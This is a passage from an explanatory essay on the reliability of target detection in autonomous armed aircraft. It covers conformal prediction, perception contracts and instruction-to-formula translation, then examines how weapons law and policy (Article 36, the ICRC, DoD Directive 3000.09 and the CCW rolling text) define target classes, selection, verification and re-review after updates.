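Small classes cause a different problem. Suppose the 99 scenes consist of 60 vehicles, 31 tractors and 8 other objects. For the 8 others, the cut-off is at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but the list has only 8 entries. The cut-off therefore becomes infinite, and "other" enters every label set. The aircraft is then safe but useless, because it never obtains the set {vehicle}. In *SCP-NL2TL*, a paper on translating instructions into formulas, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note a similar drawback of calibrating by group. Each group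 has fewer samples, so the smallest error rate that can be certified for it may be larger.

The method is also limited when decoys and tanks produce identical images. Suppose the engineers add "decoy" as a class and require 90 percent coverage for it. The label set must then include "decoy" for at least 90 percent of these images, whichever object they show, so the aircraft can obtain the set {vehicle} for at most 10 percent of real tanks. The method correctly reports the ambiguity, but the aircraft loses nearly all its targets.

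### Calibration in one place, flight in another

All these rates assume that the new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. Their calibration environments had nine trees in fixed rows and midday light, while the new ones had one to ten trees in random places and dawn or dusk light. At a target of 90 percent, the share of environments in which all label sets were correct fell from 90.2 to 80.3 percent. The share of missions completed fell from 96.7 to 93.4 percent, still above the target. The number and arrangement of the trees mattered more than the light. Moving from a test range to a foreign battlefield would be a much larger change.

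Lindemann and colleagues describe several ways to deal with such a shift. One, robust conformal prediction, requires a limit on how much the new scenes can differ. Engineers can measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources. A gap of up to 5 percentage points can lower coverage by at most 5 points, so they aim for 95 percent to guarantee 90. With 99 scenes, that means taking the 95th smallest value. If the gap may reach 10 points, they have to aim for 100 percent, and every set then includes every label.

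The limit is also hard to justify. It has to come from knowledge of where the aircraft will fly, and an enemy who changes a vehicle's camouflage has no reason to stay within the limit.

Weighted conformal prediction suits a narrower case, in which the mix of images changes but the relation between images and labels stays the same. If dusk scenes are four times as common in the new area as in the calibration set, they get four times the weight. This keeps the label sets from becoming unnecessarily large. But engineers have to know how much more common each kind of image is in the new area, and no weight can make up for a type of scene that is missing from the calibration set. New decoys violate the method's assumption, since an image that would once have been correctly labeled "tank" may now show a decoy.

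Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about the source and corrects itself during use. If α_t is the permitted error rate at step t, the next one is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the last label set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.045 and makes the next sets larger, while each success raises it by 0.005. Over a long time, the share of misses approaches α. The method therefore suits a delivery robot that soon finds out whether it was right. The armed aircraft may get no such feedback, and a rate that holds only in the long run does not protect the first tractor.

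### Perception contracts

Conformal prediction gives an error rate for the labels. A perception contract instead gives a bound on perception error, which the controller's proof assumes and engineers test separately. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract M for a perception module h by two requirements. M must allow every output that h can produce, at least under some relevant range of conditions, and the complete system must stay within its safe states when M replaces h.

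A drone landing on a pad makes a simple example. Let x be its true distance to the left or right of the center line, in meters, and let x̂ be the camera's estimate. At each step, the controller moves the drone back by half the estimated distance:

x′ = x − 0.5x̂

Suppose the contract is |x̂ − x| ≤ 0.2, in daylight and below 10 meters. The new distance is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. If the drone starts within 1 meter of the line, it is within 0.6 meters after one step and never leaves the 1-meter corridor. The proof covers every estimate the contract allows, without modeling pixels. It would still work with errors of up to 1 meter, which is the weakest contract that keeps the drone in the corridor with this controller. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a set of case studies on landing aircraft by camera, compares contracts to weakest assumptions of this kind. Engineers prove that the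 system is safe if perception meets the assumption, and they check separately whether it does.

That check relies on tests because the real perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof that the system meets the contract. The researchers instead compare recorded inputs and outputs. The 2026 paper reports that earlier contracts, built from data, supported rigorous proofs that a car stays in its lane. Those proofs assume that the perception system meets its contract, and the evidence for this covers only the conditions in which the data were collected.

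Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used an inverse contract, which takes the camera's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed a quadcopter safely on a pad despite vision errors, while one without it failed.

For the armed aircraft, contracts work well for position. With a tested bound of 30 meters on the error in a target's estimated location, planners can shrink the approved area by 30 meters on every side and prove that a target is inside the original area if its estimated location is inside the smaller one.

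The class is harder to handle because a label has no small errors that a controller can correct at the next step. A contract for "vehicle" would have to be G(reported → vehicle) under stated conditions, which is line 2 of the earlier proof. Writing line 2 as a contract is still useful because engineers must then name the conditions, and testers have a specific claim to try to refute.

### The right formula with a false proposition

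Conformal prediction can also guarantee a translation from English into LTL, but this guarantee does not cover perception. The translator in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a formula piece by piece. For each piece, it gives a language model the same question ten times and scores each answer by how often it appears. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a set of acceptable answers. If the set contains more than one, the software queries a second language model, and if the two together still leave several answers, it asks the user.

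The guarantee is

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

where ξ is the English instruction, φ is the formula, and ≡ means that exactly the same plans satisfy both. The team tested it on instructions for a delivery robot, such as "Never pick up crate 8". With targets of 95, 97 and 99 percent, the translator got 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 percent right. At the highest target, it needed the user's help with 4 percent of formulas, compared with 36.5 percent when it had no second model.

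This strong result about language assumes that the user picks the right answer when asked and that instructions resemble those in the calibration set. One instruction in the team's data contained an ambiguous "while" that allowed two formulas. The researchers chose one as correct, so the guarantee is relative to their reading.

The translation guarantee does not cover perception errors. Suppose the translator turns "loiter until you detect a vehicle, then engage it" into exactly the right formula, but the detector then reports a tractor. The aircraft attacks the wrong object even though the translation guarantee held. A commander therefore needs a second guarantee for perception. If the translation fails in at most 5 percent of missions and perception in at most 10 percent, both succeed in at least 85 percent.

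The translator's choice of words can also affect the target class. To count the language model's answers, ConformalNL2LTL merges propositions whose texts have a similarity of at least 0.75 and keeps the more frequent one. The paper gives "vehicle" and "car" as an example of two terms for the same object. The difference is harmless for a delivery robot in a parking lot, but on the aircraft "car" would exclude tanks and favor civilian traffic. An open-vocabulary detector would also treat the two words as different queries.

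Wang and colleagues take a different approach to translation, using software that either accepts or withholds each formula. One check translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original instruction. Another repeats the translation to see whether the results agree. Wang and colleagues calibrate the cut-off for acceptance so that the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong stays below a chosen limit.

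An engineer could apply the same calibration to the decision to fire. The engineer would take recorded flights with known contents, count a flight as an error if any object outside the target class ever scored above the threshold, and raise the threshold until the error rate met the budget. This addresses the commander's concern more closely than coverage does, because it directly limits mistaken attacks. With 999 recorded flights, the smallest budget the method can certify is 0.1 percent. But the budget applies to all flights, including those that end without a shot. If the aircraft fires on only one flight in a hundred, a budget of 0.1 percent still allows one attack in ten to hit the wrong object.

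## Target classes in weapons law and policy

Engineers can't set an error budget for mistaken attacks until someone decides which attacks count as mistakes. A rule about autonomous weapons can concern what the commander intends to hit or what makes the weapon fire. A learned detector can respond to things the commander doesn't intend to hit, so the aircraft may attack an unintended target even though the mission complies with a rule about intentions.

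### Target profiles and intended targets

In weapons policy, a sensor-triggered weapon's target profile is the set of conditions under which it applies force. Article 36, a British organization that works for public scrutiny of weapons, proposed in its 2019 discussion paper *Target profiles* that governments base new rules on this concept. The paper covers every weapon in which a machine analyzes sensor data and then applies force at a time and place that no person has specified. It excludes ordinary shells and bombs because a person chooses where and when they strike.

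Land mines are the simplest example. The people who lay an anti-personnel mine intend it for enemy soldiers, but its target profile is typically a weight of more than 10 kilograms on a pressure plate. Civilians, animals and vehicles fit that profile too. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, so fewer things set it off.

In the notation used earlier, an image fits the armed aircraft's profile if the detector's score reaches θ and any other requirements for firing are met, such as being inside the approved area. Without those other requirements, T(c) is the set of objects that fit the profile under conditions c. The target class K is what Article 36 calls the intended target set. The organization draws the two sets as overlapping circles and treats the mismatch between them as the main problem that users of such weapons have to manage.

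Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to hit enemy armored vehicles and launches a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. Civilian cars also fit this profile. If the area contains 5 armored vehicles and 20 cars, and the weapon is equally likely to come across any of them first, it has a 20 percent chance of hitting an armored vehicle. Article 36 concludes that the commander has to know everything that can trigger the weapon, including objects nobody wants to attack. It also warns against testing such a weapon only on armored vehicles and then telling the commander that it targets armored vehicles. A detector tested only on the US Army's ten filmed targets could easily be misdescribed in the same way.

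Machine learning makes it harder to know what a weapon will fire at. People may be unable to find out which features of an object trigger recognition, and objects that trigger it by mistake may not look like the target to a person. Article 36 accepts that a commander need not know the sensor values behind a profile, but somebody must have tested the weapon well enough to tell the commander what it will fire at in practice.

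### What a limit on "types of targets" restricts

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for limits on the types of targets that autonomous weapons may attack, such as allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature. Tanks qualify, but trucks do not, because they become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. Judged by its wording alone, an order that names "tank" would therefore meet this limit, but one that names "vehicle" would not.

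Even for "tank", it is unclear whether such a rule restricts the target class or the target profile. If it restricts the class, the commander complies by approving only tanks, and a lawyer can check this by reading the order. An attack on a tractor that the detector reported as a tank would then not break the rule, though it might break others.

If the rule restricts the profile, the tractor case violates it, because an object of a forbidden type triggered the weapon. This reading protects civilians better, but few weapons could comply with it literally. Even the Harpy's list of radio frequencies can match a civilian radar. Nobody could demonstrate that a learned detector complies, since tests cover only a sample of the objects in the world.

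A workable rule would need to restrict K to permitted objects and require evidence, for stated conditions, of how rarely anything outside K triggers the detector. Article 36's proposals address the remaining risk. Where a profile may capture both civilian and military objects, states could forbid its use in places where the two are mixed, or require measures that keep civilians out. Protecting civilians would then depend less on the detector and more on the choice of area, where people can check compliance more easily.

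Mine law offers a precedent for dealing with both. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its design purpose, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Diplomats also worried about anti-vehicle mines with very sensitive fuzes, because their profile came close to that of an anti-personnel mine even though their makers intended them for vehicles.

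Article 36 would prohibit profiles that represent people, on the moral ground that weapons using such profiles reduce people to data points before killing them. The prohibition would not cover an aircraft that looks for vehicles, even though its attacks kill the crews, because Article 36's paper distinguishes profiling people from harming them as a result of an attack.

Protective clauses, such as G(engage → ¬person) or a condition ¬ambulance, tend to reverse the legal presumption that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because a civilian object that the software doesn't recognize gets no benefit from the clause. Article 36 also fears that commanders will use a weapon in more places because such a clause seems to make it safe. It suggests estimating civilian harm as if the clause were absent. The aircraft could still hold its fire when it detected an ambulance,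 but the commander would have to justify the mission as if it couldn't. This precaution is sensible because a single missed detection can easily defeat the clause. Article 36 finds simpler cases manageable, such as a ship's missile defense that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

### Did the operator select a target?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies US weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

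The glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. It excludes general classes of targets and specific types of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

The aircraft in the running example is an autonomous weapon under the directive because the operator approved only a class, "vehicle", and the detector, with its threshold, selects the individual vehicle. Replacing "vehicle" with the name of one model of tank would narrow the mission but not change this classification.

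The directive allows such a weapon if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before it enters service. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as those that protect bases from incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, but an aircraft that hunts vehicles is not. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

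The formula alone does not show whether a mission is semi-autonomous or autonomous. The directive counts munitions that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if the users' procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker finds only the targets an operator selected. Suppose an operator has watched three trucks stop at a crossroads, draws an approved area 200 meters across and sets a deadline of two minutes. The detector recognizes only the class "vehicle", but the three trucks are probably the only vehicles it will detect. There is a good case for calling this mission semi-autonomous. A mission with the same formula and detector would be autonomous if the area were 60 square kilometers, the deadline were two hours and the operator had seen no trucks in advance.

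Cases in between are unclear. Just Security notes that the directive's examples repeat the word "particular", which suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but that the Pentagon has not said how narrowly defined a group must be. It is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the tank formation as a target would be responsible for an unlawful attack if the tanks scattered before the drones arrived.

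How a force uses a weapon can matter as much as the weapon's software. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones could apparently carry out a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. In the formula, this requirement corresponds to a proposition "confirmed" that becomes true only when a person has looked at the object and approved the attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could complete an attack if the signal dropped.

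The directive uses the world reading to define mistakes. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and its glossary lists decoys among the causes of failure. If the aircraft destroys an inflatable tank, engineers can correctly report that the flight satisfied the formula on the detector reading, but the Pentagon would still consider it a failure.

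These provisions date from January 2023 and may change. Just Security reports that the White House instructed the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, which set a deadline in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

### The draft definition in Geneva

Governments are discussing similar definitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The chair of its expert group keeps a non-binding draft, called the rolling text, and revises it between sessions. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces how the draft has changed.

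| Version | What an autonomous weapon can do without an operator |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage a target, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage |

If a weapon must "identify" targets by itself to count as autonomous, a government could claim that its engineers did the identifying when they trained the detector. The December 2025 version closes this loophole with a new subparagraph, under which a weapon can still be autonomous when people have set the parameters of its targets. The June 2026 version adds an exclusion, which removes a weapon from the definition when the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged".

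The aircraft with the approved word "vehicle" therefore counts as autonomous under the definition used in Geneva too, because its operator specified only a characteristic of the targets. "The vehicles at the northern depot" is harder to classify. It could describe a group that somebody has determined or only a set of potential targets, and the vehicles in it may change before the aircraft arrives.

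In September 2025 the experts also discussed a definition of identification, in which a weapon scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a "pre-determined target profile". By that definition, a weapon that matches a decoy to its profile has identified a target. The December text left the definition out. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the debate, and they look quite different in the running example.

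| Meaning of "identify" | In the example |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is there | The detector separates a shape from the background |
| Match an object to a profile | The shape scores at least θ for "vehicle" |
| Recognize one target chosen in advance | Software confirms that this is the truck the commander picked |
| Set the criteria before launch | Engineers train the detector, and the commander approves "vehicle" |
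| Classify an object in law | Somebody determines that the object is a military objective |

A statement such as "the aircraft identified a military target" can be true in the sense that an object matched a target profile, but its audience may take it as a legal finding. The proposition "vehicle" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean either that the detector reported a vehicle or that a vehicle is actually there.

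### Verification before launch or after it

In NATO's procedures, target selection is a series of filters, so Sari does not accept that either the operator or the machine simply "selects" the target. Political leaders decide which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then look for candidates, check the intelligence, review whether each one is a lawful target and rank those that remain. Just before an attack, the unit must confirm that the object in front of it is the approved target. An autonomous weapon usually takes over only the last filters, because it lacks the data and computing power of a headquarters.

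On this account, the operator who approved the class "vehicle" did part of the selecting and the detector did the rest. The directive uses "selection" more narrowly, to mean identifying an individual target or a specific group, so approving a class does not count as selection. Much of this disagreement is about what "selection" means, but it also bears on a legal duty.

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four elements. One way to assign them in the running example is this:

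| Element of verification | Who or what could contribute |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff who study the area before launch, then the aircraft's camera |
| Assessing its reliability | Engineers who test the detector, then its score and threshold |
| Legal characterization | The commander and lawyers, who decide what kinds of vehicle are lawful targets |
| Picking out the individual object | The detector, after launch |

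Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object of the attack, so it continues until that object has been identified. An operator who launches an aircraft to look for members of a class therefore cannot complete the verification at launch. The same holds for proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected, because nobody can finish weighing the harm from an attack before the target is found.

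The ICRC takes the opposite view. According to Sari, it suggests in a 2026 paper that the operator must fully discharge the duty before launch, and it holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. The organization Article 36 similarly argues that human responsibility under the law erodes if commanders assume that the machine will later separate soldiers from civilians.

If verification must be complete at launch, the commander has to know in advance that everything in the area that could trigger the detector is a military objective. This may be possible in an area from which civilians have been kept out, but not on a road with mixed traffic, however accurate the detector. If verification continues during the flight, the detector performs part of it, and its error rates become evidence of whether the commander did everything feasible.

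Sari's reading fits the treaty text well, since it is hard to verify an object before anyone knows which object it is. But a detector may not be able to perform a duty that continues after launch. A match with the profile shows only that an object looks like a truck that annotators labeled, not that the truck carries ammunition rather than food or that its crew is still fighting. A commander who accepts Sari's argument may therefore still have to keep a radio link open for human confirmation, or shrink the area enough to meet the ICRC's stricter demand.

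### When an update makes a reviewed weapon a new one

Reviews happen at particular times, but a detector may change every few weeks. Retraining or compressing the detector, or adjusting its threshold, can change what triggers the weapon without changing the mission formula. Whether such a change requires a new review depends on which review is involved.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol, but a Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary does not define "modification", so it is unclear whether installing new model weights counts as one.

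The senior officials' review has a more detailed test. A changed version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if certain features "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that it falls outside their approval. The right-hand column below lists those features, and how they apply to a detector is a matter of interpretation.

| Change | Feature it could affect |
|---|---|
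| New weights, same program | System algorithms, if the weights count as part of the algorithm |
| Threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 | System algorithms, though only one number has changed |
| Query changed from "fuel truck" to "van" | Intended target sets |
| Same detector, new region | Intended operational environments |
| Enemy introduces a new decoy | Expected adversarial countermeasures |

Because the test refers to "intended" targets, it can miss changes in what the detector actually reports. If a retrained detector begins to report tractors, the trigger set grows but the intended target set stays the same. Such an update needs a new senior review only if someone decides that the algorithm has changed substantially. Average accuracy would be a poor guide to that decision because many individual outputs can change while the average hardly moves, as with Rane's compressed networks.

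The testing provisions are broader and cover any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Each change must be appropriately tested to make sure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. Every new or revised operating state needs additional tests. Changes to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between operating states, may require new tests of the whole system.

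A retrained detector might not trigger the provision on operating states. In the running example, the states are "waiting", "done" and "failed", and the transitions between them depend on labels. A new detector leaves the states and transitions unchanged but alters which objects in the world send the aircraft from "waiting" to "done". A tester who took the mission automaton as the matrix would find it identical after the update, so the new detector would have to be tested under the general requirement to test any change. A natural way to meet that requirement would be to keep a set of stored images that every version must label correctly.

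The directive also covers detectors that stay the same while their surroundings change. Before a weapon enters service, the officials have to verify that monitoring can identify changes in environment, data inputs and use that could cause failures. They also have to see a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behavior, so frequent updates are part of the design and testers have to keep up with them.

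Weapons that change their own target profiles during a mission pose a harder problem. The organization Article 36 reports that states in the CCW talks have generally argued for a new review when a change significantly affects how a weapon operates. It foresees that if reviewers approve a weapon's ability to alter its profile, the owner could avoid further reviews by arguing that each later alteration leaves the approved weapon unchanged. Article 36 rejects that argument because what counts as a target is central to any legal understanding of a weapon. Its proposed rule would prohibit profiles that change or develop during use. Users could still switch profiles between missions if reviewers had approved each one for that system and the commander understood it.

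Under this rule, an onboard language model could not rewrite the target query in flight, but a crew could choose one from a tested list before takeoff. The rule would also prevent some useful corrections, such as dropping a query that is found to match civilian vans, unless it allowed changes that only remove objects from the trigger set. Such changes include raising θ but usually not replacing one query with another.

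Requiring a full legal and senior review of every new weights file would probably also do harm, because units might keep a poor detector to avoid the delay. It would make more sense to test each file as a new configuration, and to repeat the legal and senior reviews when tests find that new kinds of object trigger the weapon or when the unit moves outside the tested conditions. National reviews could apply this rule, though Article 36 points out that each state conducts its own and assesses weapons only against existing law.

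### The counter-drone memorandum

A recent US policy on a related kind of weapon specifies when a change to a system requires another safety review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026, to speed up approvals for weapons against drones. According to a press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, once the services have reviewed a system's safety, they will not review it again for the same configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

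This test governs safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. It does not govern legal reviews or apply to an aircraft that attacks vehicles. It is also partly circular as a model for learned detectors, because finding out whether a retrained detector creates a new risk requires comparing it with the old one, which is much of the work of repeating the review.

Whether the exemption covers a retrained detector also depends on the meaning of "configuration". If the word includes the network's weights, a retrained detector is a new configuration and is not exempt. If it refers only to hardware and the main program, the detector keeps its clearance until somebody shows a new risk.

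The memorandum generally limits legal reviews to ten days after the reviewers receive the necessary information. It also requires approval authorities to use existing documents when another service or agency has already cleared a component or a use case and the commander faces the same threat. Reuse saves time with radios and mounts, which behave much the same from base to base, but a detector's test results from one base may be a poor guide to its performance at another with different weather, backgrounds and air traffic.

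A corrected copy followed on November 5. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it reroutes completed legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The new version also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum has no similar label for the risk of approving too early, but it directs commanders to weigh the risk of using a system alongside the risk of delay. The press release adds that the memorandum authorizes no compromise of public safety. The guidance is urgent because unauthorized drones have repeatedly flown over American bases.

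### What is known of the Kargu-2 and the V2U

The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, comes up regularly as evidence that machines already select targets in war. A United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote in March 2021 that forces there had used it a year earlier against retreating fighters, and said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. STM disputes that the weapon was autonomous. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

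Even if the panel's account is entirely accurate, it does not establish whether the munition was autonomous under the US directive. The account describes attacks without a data connection between operator and munition. The munition may have searched for anything that matched a profile, which would make it autonomous, or an operator may have chosen a particular convoy before launch and left only the final approach to the software, which would make it semi-autonomous. Sari adds that the account does not establish that the munition performed the earlier steps of selection, such as checking the intelligence and validating the target.

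The description of the Russian V2U loitering munition as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The weapon can reportedly operate where jamming blocks radio control. Ukrainian specialists may well have examined wreckage, but finding a computer powerful enough to recognize vehicles does not prove that the weapon attacked any without human approval.

No list of classes, confidence threshold or test result for either weapon appears to be public. Even if both did attack without an operator, outsiders could not tell which objects fit their target profiles.
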